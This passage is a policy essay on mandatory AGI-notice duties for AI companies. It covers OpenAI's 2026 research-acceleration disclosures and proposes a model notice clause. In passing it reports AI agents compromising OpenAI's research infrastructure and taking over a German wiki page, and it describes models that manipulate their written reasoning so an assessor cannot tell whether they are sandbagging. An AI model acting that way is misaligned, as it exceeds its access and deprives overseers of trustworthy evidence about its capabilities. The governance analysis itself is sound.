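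The same episode supports the objection that disclosure moves markets. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay report in *The world is not ending* (2026) that a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. The government issued its warning on 2 December, three days before the companies explained their part. A single statement with figures, published while stock exchanges were closed, would probably have caused less confusion. Prices would still move, but they should move when investors learn something important.

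Finally, a duty to announce might reward hype, since a company that needs money would welcome an official reason to say it has AGI. But companies can already make that claim without anyone checking it. When OpenAI declared a research milestone in September, Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that the company had set the goal, written the definition, measured the result and graded itself. A duty to publish specific results and have an outsider assess them would make exaggeration harder.

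On balance, the case for confidential notice to a regulator is strong. The case for telling the public is good too, provided the company has time to check the claim and secure its computers.

### What OpenAI has reported voluntarily

That September milestone illustrates how much a company can tell the public. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on the 6th, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

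OpenAI backed this up with internal figures. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI also disclosed that people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

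The report also disclosed that OpenAI had shut down part of its training system on 20 July after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and that it had paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. The report left out a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki page. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that evidence of this incident had emerged a few days earlier and that OpenAI had failed to disclose it.

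OpenAI published its second *Research acceleration* report (2026) on 18 November. Its main results, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), were that agents independently completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models.

Four days later, Pachocki published the training data. They measure how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. For each fragment of text, researchers take the probability that the model gave to the fragment that actually came next, take the negative logarithm, and average the results. Lower scores are better. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main figures:

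| Score | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability given to the right fragment |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| About 0.76 | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 | Further "transformative capabilities", which OpenAI expects | 50% to 51% |

(The last column assumes natural logarithms, which are standard for this measure.)

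The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, plus an unreleased one. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the score fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing all this, and in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called on Anthropic and Google to do the same. But no law required OpenAI to tell the public how much research its agents do or how its unreleased model scored. California's attorney general might have obtained the figures by subpoena, but would have needed an investigation to justify one. OpenAI chose the measures and the dates, and it can stop whenever it likes. It argues that the law should require companies to track their progress publicly,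 but it promises to balance its own future transparency against "the need to protect security and proprietary information".

### The parts of the duty

#### Measures and tests

A notice duty should depend on measurements instead of the word AGI, so that the board can't escape it by arguing about the definition. The DAF-AGI framework found gaps in OpenAI's wording that allow such arguments. The terms companies favour also change, and Willison (2026) suggested in September that recursive self-improvement was OpenAI's "new AGI".

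No single measurement is good enough. *The Closing Window* concedes that tests often miss important abilities, which makes it hard to set a clear limit. A particular problem with the prediction score is that it reflects only the first stage of training. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that the abilities of models anyone can download kept rising even when the score stayed the same, at about half the rate at which the best such models improved. A company could therefore keep its score above a limit of 0.70 and still build a much better system.

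It is safer to use several rough measures and let any one of them trigger a confidential notice. False alarms will happen, but they do little harm at that stage. But the tests must exist before the duty begins. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticized OpenAI's blueprint on these grounds, arguing that its apparent list of obligations is really a sequence with unstated prerequisites.

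A fixed testing schedule, with any missed test treated as a breach, stops a board from avoiding bad news by not testing. The schedule shouldn't depend on a product launch, because a company can keep a powerful system for its own use. OpenAI's blueprint addresses this by proposing periodic independent assessments that would cover highly capable internal systems.

The tests also need to be frequent. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the 2022 to 2025 pace, but it takes less than five months at the 2026 pace, so the whole change could happen between two annual tests.

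#### Decisions and deadlines

Someone must be responsible for deciding whether the system has passed. Otherwise, each director can assume that another is doing it. An outside assessor should be able to start a check without waiting for that person. The expert panel in OpenAI's 2025 contract with Microsoft had no announced way to start a check, so OpenAI could keep it idle by not declaring AGI.

In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, the policy writer Dean Ball similarly criticizes state AI laws for having no way to verify that companies follow their own safety plans. Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, thinks the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Courts would expect good faith from whoever makes the decision, but that person could be honest and still be wrong.

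A deadline keeps the company from delaying the news until a convenient moment, such as the day after a share sale. The deadline should run from the date a fact occurs, not the date of a vote. The EU's notification rule works this way, but its two-week limit is too long to help the buyers in the running case. OpenAI already supports this type of duty for another kind of event. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) calls for companies to give prompt written notice when their models break into another organisation's protected systems.

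The duty also needs a default, or the decider could stall. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the company may release its model if the government's evaluator misses its deadline. That is reasonable for a product launch, because a slow agency could otherwise block it indefinitely. A notice duty should instead require the company to tell people if nobody decides in time.

#### Recipients, enforcement and amendment

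Telling recipients in the right order answers most of the objections to disclosure. The company can tell directors and safety officials within a day, and a regulator soon afterwards. Business partners and buyers of shares need to know before they commit themselves, while the public can wait for the check. A private notice can include details that would be dangerous in a public one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the useful information into capabilities, usage, safety measures and governance, and weighs the benefits and risks of disclosing each.

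A precise promise can still fail if nobody has the right to enforce it. OpenAI once promised a safety team 20% of its computing power, but Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI's new industrial policy for the intelligence age is a policymercial* says the team received only 1–2%, on ageing hardware. The precise figure made the shortfall easy to see, but the team had no obvious way to make OpenAI provide the rest. The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September has the same weakness. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

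A company that expects to pass a test could also change it. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". This would tell the public about a change but wouldn't prevent one. A stronger rule would require an outsider's consent to any change in the test, and the changed test would never apply to a system already in training.

### A model clause

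The following clause is an illustration and is not ready to sign. Schedule B would list several hundred week-long tasks for qualified people in many occupations. Schedule C would set a score on a secret prediction test.

> 1. An Event occurs when a system, or a combination of systems, completes half the tasks in Schedule B without human help or reaches the score in Schedule C. An Event also occurs when a senior researcher tells an officer that a system meets the company's definition of AGI.
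> 2. Every 30 days, the company and its affiliates shall test every system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, using the best tools available to their staff. A test more than seven days late is a breach and counts as an Event.
> 3. The attorney general shall appoint an Assessor, whom the company shall pay. The Assessor may inspect any system or test record at any time and may declare an Event.
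> 4. After an Event, the company shall give written notice:
>    - within one day, to every director and the parent's safety committee
>    - within two business days, in confidence, to the attorney general
>    - within four business days, in confidence, to any partner whose contract depends on AGI
>    - before any sale of shares closes, in confidence, to the buyers.
> 5. Within 14 days of an Event, the safety committee and the Assessor shall each decide whether the system has met Schedule B or Schedule C. If either does not decide in time, its answer counts as yes.
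> 6. If either answer is yes, the company shall publish the results and the Assessor's report within 30 days of the Event. The attorney general may extend this by up to 60 days for security reasons.
> 7. This clause does not end any licence or delay any notice that the law requires sooner.
> 8. The attorney general, any director and anyone entitled to notice may enforce this clause.
> 9. An amendment requires the attorney general's written consent and 60 days' public notice. It does not apply to a system whose training has already begun.

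To make all of this binding, the company would have to sign an agreement with the attorney general, put the board's duties in its certificate of incorporation, and repeat the buyers' and partner's rights in their contracts.

The clause would change the running case considerably:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 14 December | The head of research tells the chief executive that the system meets the AGI definition. This is an Event, even if the claim is wrong. |
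| Tuesday 15 December | Every director and the parent's safety committee must know. |
| Wednesday 16 December | The attorney general must have a confidential notice. |
| Thursday 17 December | The board meets and decides what to do about the licence. A vote cannot stop the notices, and neither can a decision not to vote. |
| Friday 18 December | The partner must have a notice by the end of the day. The buyers must have theirs before they pay. |
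| Monday 28 December | The safety committee and the Assessor must decide. |
| Wednesday 13 January | The company publishes the results, unless both answers were no or the attorney general has allowed more time. |
| Sunday 14 March | The longest possible extension ends. |

If the head of research is wrong, the matter can end on 28 December without any public announcement, though the company should correct what it told the partner and the buyers. If the chief executive keeps the news from the directors, the company is in breach by Tuesday night, and the Assessor should learn of the result anyway from the next monthly test.

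Existing stockholders get less from the clause. They hear nothing before the sale unless the company needs their vote, and the buyers will gladly pay the old price if they think the news is good. The directors would at least have three days to consider whether they can postpone or renegotiate the sale.

### How a determined board could still evade it

The easiest way to avoid giving notice is to discourage talk of AGI. A chief executive could let it be known that senior researchers should never mention it, and then only the tests could trigger a notice.

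The company could then try to do badly on the tests. It might leave out a useful tool and claim that staff don't use it. Leaving out a tool can lower a score a great deal, as GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The Assessor also might not be able to tell from a model's written reasoning whether the model was performing as well as it could. Kahn reports Pachocki's warning that models such as Astra can manipulate that reasoning, and can sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

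A board could also divide the work between systems. Suppose five specialised systems can each do a different 15% of the tasks in Schedule B. Together they would pass easily at 75%, but the company could keep them apart until after each monthly test. OpenAI's figures show how quickly researchers can move work between models. When it restricted Astra in August, the computing power that Astra-class models used in the training work it analysed fell by 59.2% in a week. Other models used 17.2% more, which made up for about 85% of the drop and implies that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI wasn't evading anything, but a company that wanted to avoid a rule about one system could move work to others in much the same way.

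A company can also send too many notices. If it reports an Event every month, with 400 pages of results each time, it complies with the clause but teaches officials to ignore its reports. The Assessor could point out the important report, but only if they are competent and not hoping for a well-paid job at the company.

The board might decide that breaking the clause is worth the penalty. In the running case, selling shares at the old price could shift $7.6 billion from existing stockholders to the buyers. If the directors or their friends are among the buyers, a $1 million fine like California's would hardly deter them. A statute could set the fine as a share of revenue, as the EU does, but a board that expected AGI to make the company much richer might still pay it.

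Employees are the best safeguard against all of these methods, because somebody has to run the tests, choose the tools and move the work. OpenAI's blueprint would protect staff who report safety failures or violations of the law. But employees are only a safeguard if enough of them know what is happening. If agents take over more of the research, a company could reach AGI with very few people aware of it.
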